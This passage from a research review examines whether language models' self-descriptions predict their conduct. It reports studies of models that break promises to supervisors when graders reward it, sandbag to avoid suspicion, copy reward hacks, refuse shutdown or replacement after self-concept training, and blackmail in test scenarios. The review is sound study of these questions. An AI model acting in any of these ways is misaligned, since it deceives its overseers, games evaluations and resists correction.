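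Questionnaires written for people may also miss ways that models differ. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 new items about habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models also replied to 20 everyday prompts, five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies on the same traits.

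On average, self-reports correlated only .09 with the human ratings. The highest correlation was .40, for verbosity, and the lowest was −.14, for guardedness. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than other models, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

Random error in the self-reports can't explain this. Repeated runs of the questionnaire correlated at .965 or higher, far above the .49 for internalization among Aquino and Reed's students. The human ratings were noisier, but correcting for that still left the correlations for four of the five traits between −.18 and .26. A more serious problem is that when Contreras asked about the same habits through short scenarios instead of direct statements, the models ranked in an unrelated order. The five traits are also mostly matters of style, so the study provides little direct evidence about honesty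 or kindness.

A model's description of itself can look more accurate than it is when another AI system checks it. Models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated .53 with ratings by three AI judges but only .18 with people's ratings, though both groups rated the same kind of replies. Contreras regards this difference as suggestive because it comes from one uncorrected test.

Han and colleagues tested 12 post-trained models on tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). For honesty, they checked whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy and whether it gave the same confidence on a second look. Only about 24 per cent of the links between self-reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those were in the direction that research on people would predict, close to the 50 per cent expected by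 chance. For the largest Qwen model, however, 82 per cent of the links were in that direction.

This tests whether models resemble people as well as whether they describe themselves accurately. Agreeable people tend to conform, so the researchers expected agreeable models to be sycophantic. But a model that is pleasant to users and keeps its position when they disagree can accurately call itself agreeable.

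### A description of AI assistants in general

Blandfort and Pawar also tested whether models can predict when they are likely to behave badly. For instance, if a model gives up correct answers more easily in law than in chemistry, an accurate self-description should reflect that. They tested nine models, three of them in two versions, on nine evaluations covering behaviour such as lying under pressure, cheating on tests and breaking company policy. The table shows how well different sources predicted a model's behaviour from one situation to the next.

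| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | .04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | .24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | .28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | .35 |
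| Other models' measured behaviour | .53 |

Models' answers about their behaviour were more accurate when they saw the test questions. But a model's answers matched its own behaviour barely better than they matched other models' behaviour, with correlations of .27 and .25, even though on some evaluations almost all the reliable variation was specific to the individual model. The most advanced models were no better at describing what was distinctive about their own behaviour.

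Blandfort and Pawar think models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text, and that training doesn't reward them for keeping track of their own tendencies. If so, a model's claim that "I rarely lie" is roughly the description of AI assistants in its training text, made slightly more flattering. Asking a different model how often this one lies would be about as informative.

### Where stated and chosen values agree

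Some of the gap comes from how researchers ask the questions. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values in pairs, such as truthfulness against creativity, and ranked each model's values from the answers. They then ranked the values again using 3,000 dilemmas in which different actions expressed different values. When the models had to choose one side every time, the two rankings often agreed poorly, with a correlation of about .2 for Llama 3.1 405B.

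The correlation rose to about .7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking. Agreement also rose in many other models and was higher in more capable ones. A model forced to choose between privacy and creativity in the abstract may answer more or less arbitrarily, so it makes sense to leave out its weakest preferences. But when models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, many hardly ever chose, and the correlations fell to around zero or below.

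This is the best evidence that stated values can predict choices, at least in written dilemmas, but it doesn't show that a model knows its own values. Blandfort and Pawar point out that earlier studies on both sides didn't check whether a prediction would work just as well without using the model's own statements. If nearly every model ranks truthfulness above creativity in both its statements and its choices, one model's stated ranking will predict another's choices.

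In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten American and Chinese models 3,000 real requests for advice from Reddit and had them choose between actions that expressed different values, such as security and benevolence. They calculated how often each model chose each of ten values. The resulting profiles were almost identical, with correlations of .99 or 1.00 between every pair of models, whereas correlations between pairs of people ranged from −.79 to .98.

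The models' choices matched their answers to a standard values questionnaire only weakly, at .32, compared with .41 for 47 people. These figures measure whether the values that rank high on the questionnaire also rank high in the choices, not whether a model that claims to be more benevolent than another acts more benevolently. When the researchers named a value and asked for the action that expressed it, four models picked the right one 88.7 per cent of the time, so ignorance of the values wasn't the main reason for the weak match.

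*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between seven models' preferences and their behaviour, even though the models chose consistently between pairs of outcomes. A ranking based on some of their choices predicted 94 per cent of the others.

### What the comparison with people allows

The gap between Contreras's average of .09 and the human figure of about .2 does not show that people know themselves twice as well as models do. The human figure is about moral conduct and comes from thousands of people, while Contreras compared 25 models on five mostly stylistic traits. The margin of error for Contreras's average ran from −.07 to .18, which includes .17, the human average for observed behaviour.

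Researchers would need about 194 unrelated models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of .2. With 24, they would miss it about 85 per cent of the time. Four of Contreras's 25 models came from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Models from one company tend to share training data and methods, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

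The other figures can't be ranked against the human figure of .2 because they measure different things. Huang et al. and Mahajan et al. compared the order of values, Blandfort and Pawar compared situations, and the altruism and impulsiveness gaps are differences in averages.

A low correlation across models between self-description and behaviour also wouldn't show that the self-descriptions have no effect. If 25 models all described themselves as honest, and were all equally honest because of it, there would be no differences to correlate. The studies do establish that a model's account of its own character can't replace a test of its behaviour.

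### What the grader rewards

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) varied what a model believed its audience wanted, whereas the recognition experiments varied whether people had an audience. A "belief" here is just information the model absorbed in training that affects what it does. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

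The researchers trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, because the model might have recognised a test if the instructions had stated what the grader rewarded. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty, and for another they described the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its programming task only by breaking the promise.

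| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87 per cent was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so the documents worked mostly by making it honest when honesty earned the reward. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports.

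The tests also covered trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. Across 14 evaluations, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and company leaders, while their behaviour changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear in some evaluations and doubtful in others. Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. On one point of coding style, the grader's preference shifted the behaviour of an ordinary version of the model gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points and that of a version trained to cheat by 86.

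The late version of o3 is more worrying than Martin with his watching colleagues, because its grader rewarded dishonesty and the model responded by being dishonest. But this was one training run, the versions weren't the finished product, and Højmark and colleagues didn't compare the results with the model's descriptions of itself. A model that follows its grader this closely would presumably also describe itself as honest whenever it expected that answer to score well.

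### When a model suspects a test

Models sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and the effect on their self-descriptions can be large. Contreras cites a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues in which models' answers to personality questionnaires became more socially desirable, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as they answered more items. The models had apparently detected that they were being evaluated, and the shift was larger in more capable models.

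Højmark and colleagues describe a test of whether a model would side with users or graders. One model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that. Another treated a stated grader preference as a trap. They also recount a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately handed in a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The researchers picked the first two cases by hand, so those cases show that such behaviour occurs but not how often.

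A model can suspect a test without saying so in its written reasoning. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, even where the instructions didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

Every study that compares self-reports with behaviour measures the behaviour in a test, so a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will match its self-description more closely in the laboratory than in ordinary use. In some of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations, the most advanced models misbehaved so rarely that there was nothing to predict. Blandfort and Pawar could not tell whether these models were well behaved or had recognised the evaluation.

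### Cheating in company

Other models' behaviour can matter even more than a grader's wishes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a separate session in which a model worked on a task with tools. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions banned tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task.

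Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of agents that saw only honest work.

The teammate accounted for only part of the rise from 7 to 94 per cent. The team instructions also included a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and 30 of 68 agents who worked alone with that sentence cheated. In a better comparison, which varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent.

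The agents probably copied the cheat partly because they took its acceptance as permission and partly because they had learned that it worked. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, so approval mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat.

The cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The effect seems to have come mostly from the conversation, since the model itself hadn't changed.

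Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It was the only Anthropic model in the experiments. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

Vaid measured cheating but not self-image. Aquino and colleagues thought that selfish company makes people think less about their moral self, but Vaid's experiments can't show whether anything similar happened to the agents, or whether Claude's self-image contributed to its refusal to cheat. The condition closest to a test of self-image presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt. In that condition, 72 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate, so apparent evidence of their own dishonesty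 influenced them slightly less than evidence of a teammate's. If GPT-5.6 Luna had completed a questionnaire about its honesty beforehand, the same answers would have had to predict both the 44 per cent and the 96 per cent results.

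## Experiments that change an AI's picture of itself

To study how a language model's picture of itself relates to its conduct, researchers can copy the model, *fine-tune* the copy by training it further on new examples, and compare it with the original. Psychologists can remind a person that they are moral, but they can't compare that person with a copy who has a different self-image. Researchers can also change the numbers inside a model while it writes. However, a single round of training often changes both a model's self-description and its conduct. When it does, comparing the copy with the original doesn't show whether either one affected the other.

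### Models that can describe their new habits

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky decisions or to write code with security holes. The training examples showed the behaviour without describing it. In *Tell me about yourself*, they reported that the models could still describe the behaviour when asked, an ability known as *behavioural self-awareness*.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) measured how models behaved and how they described themselves as training made them worse and then better. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, and then again on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, the models answered 320 prompts that invited insults, stereotypes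 or dangerous advice, and rated themselves on pairs of traits such as honest or dishonest and good or evil. The table shows scores averaged across the three sizes, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

| Latest training | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | .07 | .04 |
| Wrong trivia | .71 | .62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | .43 | .14 |
| Insecure code | .39 | .36 |
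| Insecure code, then secure code | .24 | .23 |

Across all 15 versions, the rank correlation between conduct and self-rating was .79, far above the .09 Contreras found across 25 models. The difference makes sense because Contreras compared ordinary models that differed mostly in style, while this training changed the models drastically. A self-report can reflect a large change in a model and still be useless for choosing between two well-behaved models.

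The third row is worrying because the models described themselves as more reformed than they were. The correct trivia undid about 83 per cent of the rise in self-rated harmfulness but only 44 per cent of the rise in harmful answers. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, because Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the worst of ten answers to each prompt. If a model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one of its ten answers will be harmful. It could therefore score .65 on harmfulness while accurately rating itself as mostly harmless.

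A model may also call itself evil because training has made its answers generally nasty, not because it is reporting anything about itself. This explanation works less well for Betley's models, which described a specific habit.

In an earlier test, *Looking Inward* (2024) reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. But Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model to predict itself also changes the behaviour it is predicting, so the model may learn to describe accurately how it used to behave. Improvement in one kind of prediction also didn't carry over to another.

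### When one bad habit spreads

Betley and colleagues found that the models that wrote insecure code also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although their training examples contained only code. Researchers call this spread from one narrow kind of bad behavior to general misconduct *emergent misalignment*.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice had a similar effect, even though the models received only a score and were never shown an example answer. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the training draws on a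 representation the model already has.

One explanation is that training on bad answers makes the model act like a character who would give them. If so, the character appears more in some contexts than in others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that it can depend on small cues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. The share rose to 25 per cent when the model was instructed to format its answers as Python code.

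A cue can also keep triggering misaligned answers after attempts to repair a model. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment, as measured by their standard questions, with about 200 harmless examples. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on 10,000 harmless examples still gave misaligned answers 0.4 per cent of the time when the coding cue was present, whereas the original model never did. That rate is low, but a company that tested the model only in ordinary conversation would find an even lower one.

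Aquino and colleagues similarly think that the situation determines which of a person's identities is active. A request for Python code can be enough to change which character a model shows, so its answers to a questionnaire about its character describe only the one that the questionnaire brought out.

### Permission to take the shortcut

A model *reward hacks* when it earns a reward without doing the task, for example by ending a program before the tests can run so that no test fails. Models that learn to do this can also become misaligned more generally. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) that models that had learned to reward hack went on to sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims. Telling the models during training that the shortcut was acceptable, a method called *inoculation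 prompting*, greatly reduced this broader misalignment, although they still took the shortcut.

One appealing interpretation of the result is that permission protects the model's view of what kind of agent it is, and that this view shapes its later conduct. Similarly, an employee who submits a false invoice against the rules may start to see herself as someone who cheats, but she has no reason to think worse of her character if her manager asked her to submit it to test the fraud controls.

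The permission could also work more simply. A model may learn to misbehave only when the training instruction is present, and then seem fine in tests without it. Dubiński and colleagues found evidence of this when they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model rarely misbehaved without any instruction, but harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought the misconduct back. In another experiment, even instructions that meant the opposite of the original sometimes triggered the unwanted character. If the model were interpreting its own past conduct, the meaning of the instruction should matter more than its wording.

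Most of these experiments trained models on answers written by other models, whereas the model in MacDiarmid and colleagues' reinforcement learning presumably learned from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions. When they repeated the exact training instruction, 11.6 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, about half as many as after training on another model's answers. Similar or opposite instructions produced no misaligned answers. The simpler explanation therefore probably accounts for only part of what MacDiarmid and colleagues found.

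Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to make a model believe that reward hacking is acceptable before it learned to hack. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own hacks. They then rewarded it for hacking coding tests, and its misalignment scores ended between .37 and .55, compared with .25 to .36 for models that had learned to hack without the documents. Instructions that permitted hacking did keep misalignment close to that of models that never learned to hack.

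The model endorsed the idea that was supposed to protect it, yet became worse than models that hadn't learned it. This counts against the view that a sincere-sounding belief about the shortcut is enough to protect a model. But Jose and Stastny measured the model's opinions about hacking, not about its own character, and they suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and misconduct. They also cite another team that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested.

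A model's answer to "who are you?" can change almost completely while most of its conduct stays the same, as one of Dubiński's experiments showed. The training data included 90 harmless answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer, and an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When the researchers repeated that instruction, the models gave their name as Hitler nearly every time, but only 13 per cent of their answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 6 per cent without the instruction.

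### Teaching a model what "I" means

The reverse experiment changes the self-description and looks for a change in conduct. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) taught five models that "I" refers to one of five things: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the current session, its family of related models, its goal or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short questions and answers, such as a statement that it ends when no copy of its weights exists. Another model checked that none of the answers expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment.

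The models then chose between options in written scenarios. The second column shows how much more often each version rejected a proposal to end the thing it identified with, compared with the untrained models. The last two columns show how often each version agreed to be shut down and replaced.

| What "I" refers to | Rise in rejections | Agreed to replacement by an identical copy | Agreed to replacement by an unrelated system |
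|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 45 points | 74% | 18% |
| Running session | 52 points | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | 27 points | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 8 points | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 24 points | 84% | 13% |

The models protected what they identified with rather than becoming more protective in general. Those that identified with something that could continue in a copy mostly accepted being replaced by a copy, while those that identified with the running session refused whether or not the replacement was a copy. In another scenario, an operator asked the model to build its own successor. In 96 per cent of cases, untrained models chose a successor that would follow the operator. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so in only 41 to 46 per cent of cases, and about as often trained the successor as a continuation of themselves.

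Hao and Ho also describe *The Consciousness Cluster*, in which James Chua and colleagues trained models to claim to be conscious. The models' preferences about shutdown, memory and monitoring also changed.

These are the best demonstrations that describing what a model is can change its choices. But the choices were answers to hypothetical questions, and none of the models had tools or could have copied itself. The descriptions also had no moral content. A model that learns "I am my weights" needs only a short inference to object when someone proposes deleting them. To act on "I am honest", it would have to recognise, for example, that booking a supplier's refund as miscellaneous income is dishonest, and then forgo any reward for balanced accounts.

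### Training a model to have a good character

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used descriptions closer to moral identity. The researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a deliberately harmful one. A larger model answered in character, and the researchers trained three smaller models to give answers more like its answers than their own. They then trained each smaller model on 10,000 reflections it had written about its new character and 2,000 conversations it had held with itself.

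The researchers distrusted self-reports, so they measured choices instead. They told a model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and another model judged the result. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of .44 before training and .87 afterwards, so the training made different models behave more like the same character. The self-descriptions may not have caused this, because the first stage of training also showed the models how the character behaves. Much of the change was also in manner. For example, when someone asked where to buy steroids, several of the characters declined, each in its own style.

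Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened earlier, before a model had any assistant character. They trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) and varied what the text said about AI. They then gave the models scenarios about subjects such as deception and avoiding shutdown, each with a good and a bad option. The invented documents they added to some of the training text covered scenarios like those in the first column of results, but not those in the second.

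| What the models read about AI | Bad choices, scenarios like the documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good AI made up only about 1 per cent of the training text, but the model trained on them still chose better after identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on documents about bad AI also ended up choosing better than the ordinary one, which a simple theory of self-fulfilling descriptions wouldn't predict. The experiment changed what models learned about AI assistants in general,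 and the main test measured written choices, not how the models described themselves.

Anthropic uses similar methods on its own products. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have and explains why. It states that it has a crucial role in training and "directly shapes Claude's behavior", but this is the company's own account and needs separate evidence.

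*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Claude models in invented situations. In one, the model is about to be shut down and finds evidence of an engineer's affair, which it could use for blackmail. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

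They also tested whether it helps to include reasons in the training examples. A model trained on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations misbehaved 15 per cent of the time, down from 22 per cent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples, in which Claude advised people about their ethical dilemmas, reduced it to about 1 per cent. Since those dilemmas were other people's and not the AI's, the model had apparently learned something more general than how to pass the test.

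Kutasov and colleagues also measured self-descriptions and found that the experimental models that gave better answers about their values tended to blackmail less. But the models described their beliefs differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, as did Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product. The older Claude Sonnet 4 also sabotaged research more often in a scenario that gave the AI another name. The models' good character seems to have been partly tied to the name Claude.

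The tests covered a few kinds of misconduct. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models sabotaged code and assisted fraud in other experimental scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards it.

### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on a constitution with instructions to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The constitution also included preferences for America and certain cheeses. The model hadn't had these preferences before, so it was easy to confirm that the training had worked. When asked to explain their choices, the trained models gave reasons that matched their version of the constitution.

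The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. After 60 rounds, the ordinary model gave harmful answers 82 per cent of the time, up from 8 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the models with a constitution. After 120 rounds there was hardly any difference between them. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm learned to give harmful answers almost as slowly as the others with a constitution, so that rule doesn't explain the delay.

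The models did differ in how they reasoned before answering. In 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the models with a constitution first argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The ordinary model did this in 34 per cent of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. Mulder and van Dijk found that excuses contributed less to repeated misconduct among people with a strong moral identity. These models seem to have learned to look for exceptions from the same training that taught them moral rules, perhaps because it included examples of a model considering the rules before answering.

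Explaining the rules made little difference in this experiment. Khursheed and colleagues compared a constitution without reasons, one that said the rules bind the model because the constitution assigns them, and one that derived the other rules from American interests. The model stopped following all three at about the same rate when it was rewarded for the opposite conduct. This doesn't contradict the Claude results, because Kutasov and colleagues varied the reasoning in examples of good conduct and didn't then reward the opposite. Khursheed and colleagues also tested only one small model, and one of their reasons for not helping someone make a weapon, "America's lead in AI depends on trust", is unusual.

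Some of the character survived a second kind of training, which rewarded cheating on coding tasks. The models with a constitution also learned to cheat on those tasks, and their cheating was worst there. But on written tasks unlike the training, they still cheated about half as often as the ordinary model.

### Steering a model's character

Researchers can also change a model's character without training it. As a model reads and writes, it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token. Many traits seem to correspond to a direction in these numbers, and researchers can find that direction and shift the activations along it.

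*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, does this from a plain description of a trait. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the method, the researchers collect answers that show the trait and answers that don't, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

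While the model writes, researchers replace each activation h with h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait that v represents, and a negative α weakens it. For instance, if v represents dishonesty and came from comparing dishonest answers with honest ones, a negative α should make the model more honest.

Wang and colleagues searched for the traits involved instead of choosing one in advance. They used a tool that breaks GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features and looked for the 1,000 that had become most active after training on bad advice. They added each of these to the original model to see which caused misconduct. Ten stood out, and the most powerful was active in text about toxic characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made a normal model misbehave, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. The team also had some evidence about self-description,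 because reasoning models rewarded for bad advice sometimes mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona", in their written reasoning.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach with four open models. Steering a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and could return misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour.

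Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction in a model's activations that separates its usual assistant character from the other characters it can play. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. For each role, they averaged the activations from the answers in which the model had taken on the role. The *Assistant Axis* is the model's average activation when it answers in its usual assistant character, minus the average across all the roles.

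Steering along this axis changed both how the models described themselves and how they behaved. Alibaba's Qwen model normally still gave its name as Qwen when playing a debugger, but when steered away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years' experience. In a separate test, the researchers told the models to play characters who would help with harmful requests. The unsteered models gave harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, and steering them towards the assistant end made such answers much rarer.

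Constant steering can damage a model's other abilities, so Lu and colleagues also tried correcting it only when it strayed too far:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h·v measures how far the model is towards the assistant end of the axis, and τ is the lowest value the researchers allow. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. At a position of 7, the formula changes nothing, because the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0. At a position of 2, it adds 3v, which brings the model back to 5. This method reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without making the models worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

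Models also drifted along the axis on their own. They stayed near the assistant end when helping with code, but moved away from it in conversations about the user's emotional problems or the model's own nature. Their position depended mostly on the latest message and much less on their previous position.

### A self or a type of character

Steering shows that something inside the model affects both what it says about itself and what it does. In the terms used for Ruth and Martin, that something is a third factor behind both, and it needn't be a view of the self. An actor playing a thief has the thief's character vividly in mind, and it affects everything he says on stage, but he doesn't think he is a thief.

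Several findings suggest that the directions represent types of character. Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis to steer models that had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as assistants. When steered towards the assistant end, the models completed the phrase "My job is to" with descriptions of the work of therapists and consultants. The axis therefore draws on a kind of helpful human that the models had learned about before they became assistants. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origins of the harmful features in their study and found stories about villains and domination.

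Distance from the assistant also doesn't measure goodness. Angels and demons are about equally far from it, but a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers.

A character type can still serve partly as a self. If the model answers "who are you?" from the same representation that guides its conduct, its answer will be informative about that conduct while the character is active. But a model's self-description doesn't always match its conduct. Earlier work on risk-taking found largely separate directions for what models report and what they do, and the models that called themselves Hitler mostly didn't answer like him. A direction that represented the model's own self should change how it describes itself but not how it describes other people. The method researchers used to extract these directions doesn't guarantee that.

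### Whether models can report what is planted in them

A model might describe itself accurately without examining itself. For example, it can say that it is a language model because its training included that sentence. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) therefore sets four conditions for introspection. The description must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. That dependence must be internal, so reading its own earlier answers doesn't count. The model must also register the state before putting it into words. If researchers make a model more likely to say "love" and it then says "I am thinking about love", their change may have produced the word without the model first registering the state.

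To test this, Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and subtracted its activations for ordinary text. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed a planted thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported one immediately and connected it with loudness or shouting. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when the difference was added at the most effective strength and place in the model. Other models succeeded less often.

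In another experiment, Lindsey put the irrelevant word "bread" into Claude's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude said it was an accident. But when he also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activations, Claude accepted the word as intended. So the model uses its internal state to decide whether an act was its own, and someone who can alter that state can make it claim an act it never chose.

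Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the finding that models can detect planted thoughts, using large open models. These models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify it, and they often named the wrong concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that the ability appears in post-training and that there were no false alarms across a range of prompts. Removing the directions involved in refusing requests improved detection by about 50 per cent, so models may be able to detect more than they normally report.

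A model that can detect a planted concept such as the word "bread" may still be unable to detect that its own character is dishonest. The planted concept stands out because it is unrelated to what the model was doing. If training has made a model dishonest, dishonesty is part of its normal activity, so a mechanism that detects anomalies would miss it.

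## What would tie an AI's moral self-model to its actions

A language model may describe itself as honest and record refunds honestly because its developer trained it to do both. The self-description would then predict how the model records refunds without influencing how it does so. To find out whether an AI's self-image affects its actions, researchers have to change the self-image and keep everything else the same.

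That picture is the system's *self-model*, its internal representation of its own traits, values and likely actions. A self-report is what the system says about them. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a self-model is causal if

P(action | do(self-model = s))

changes when s changes. The "do" means that researchers set the self-model to s themselves. Without it, the expression would only describe how often an action occurs among systems that already have the self-model s, and those systems may have much else in common, including their training. A self-model is decorative if researchers could change it without changing conduct.

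There is some reason to expect a language model's self-model to affect its actions. To continue a story, a model has to keep track of what the characters want. Anthropic gives the example of a story in which David writes a colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the same job. If a model predicts the assistant's next action in a similar way, what it has learned about the assistant's character will affect what it does, because the model takes the action it predicts.

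Agreement between an AI's statements about itself and its actions can't confirm that its self-model is tied to those actions, and the statements aren't always a good guide to the self-model either. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad altered the internal activations of three open models to study their reports about emotion-like states. When the prompt included example answers from the wrong source, the reports shifted towards those examples, although the alteration stayed the same.

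### How much of an improvement runs through the self-model

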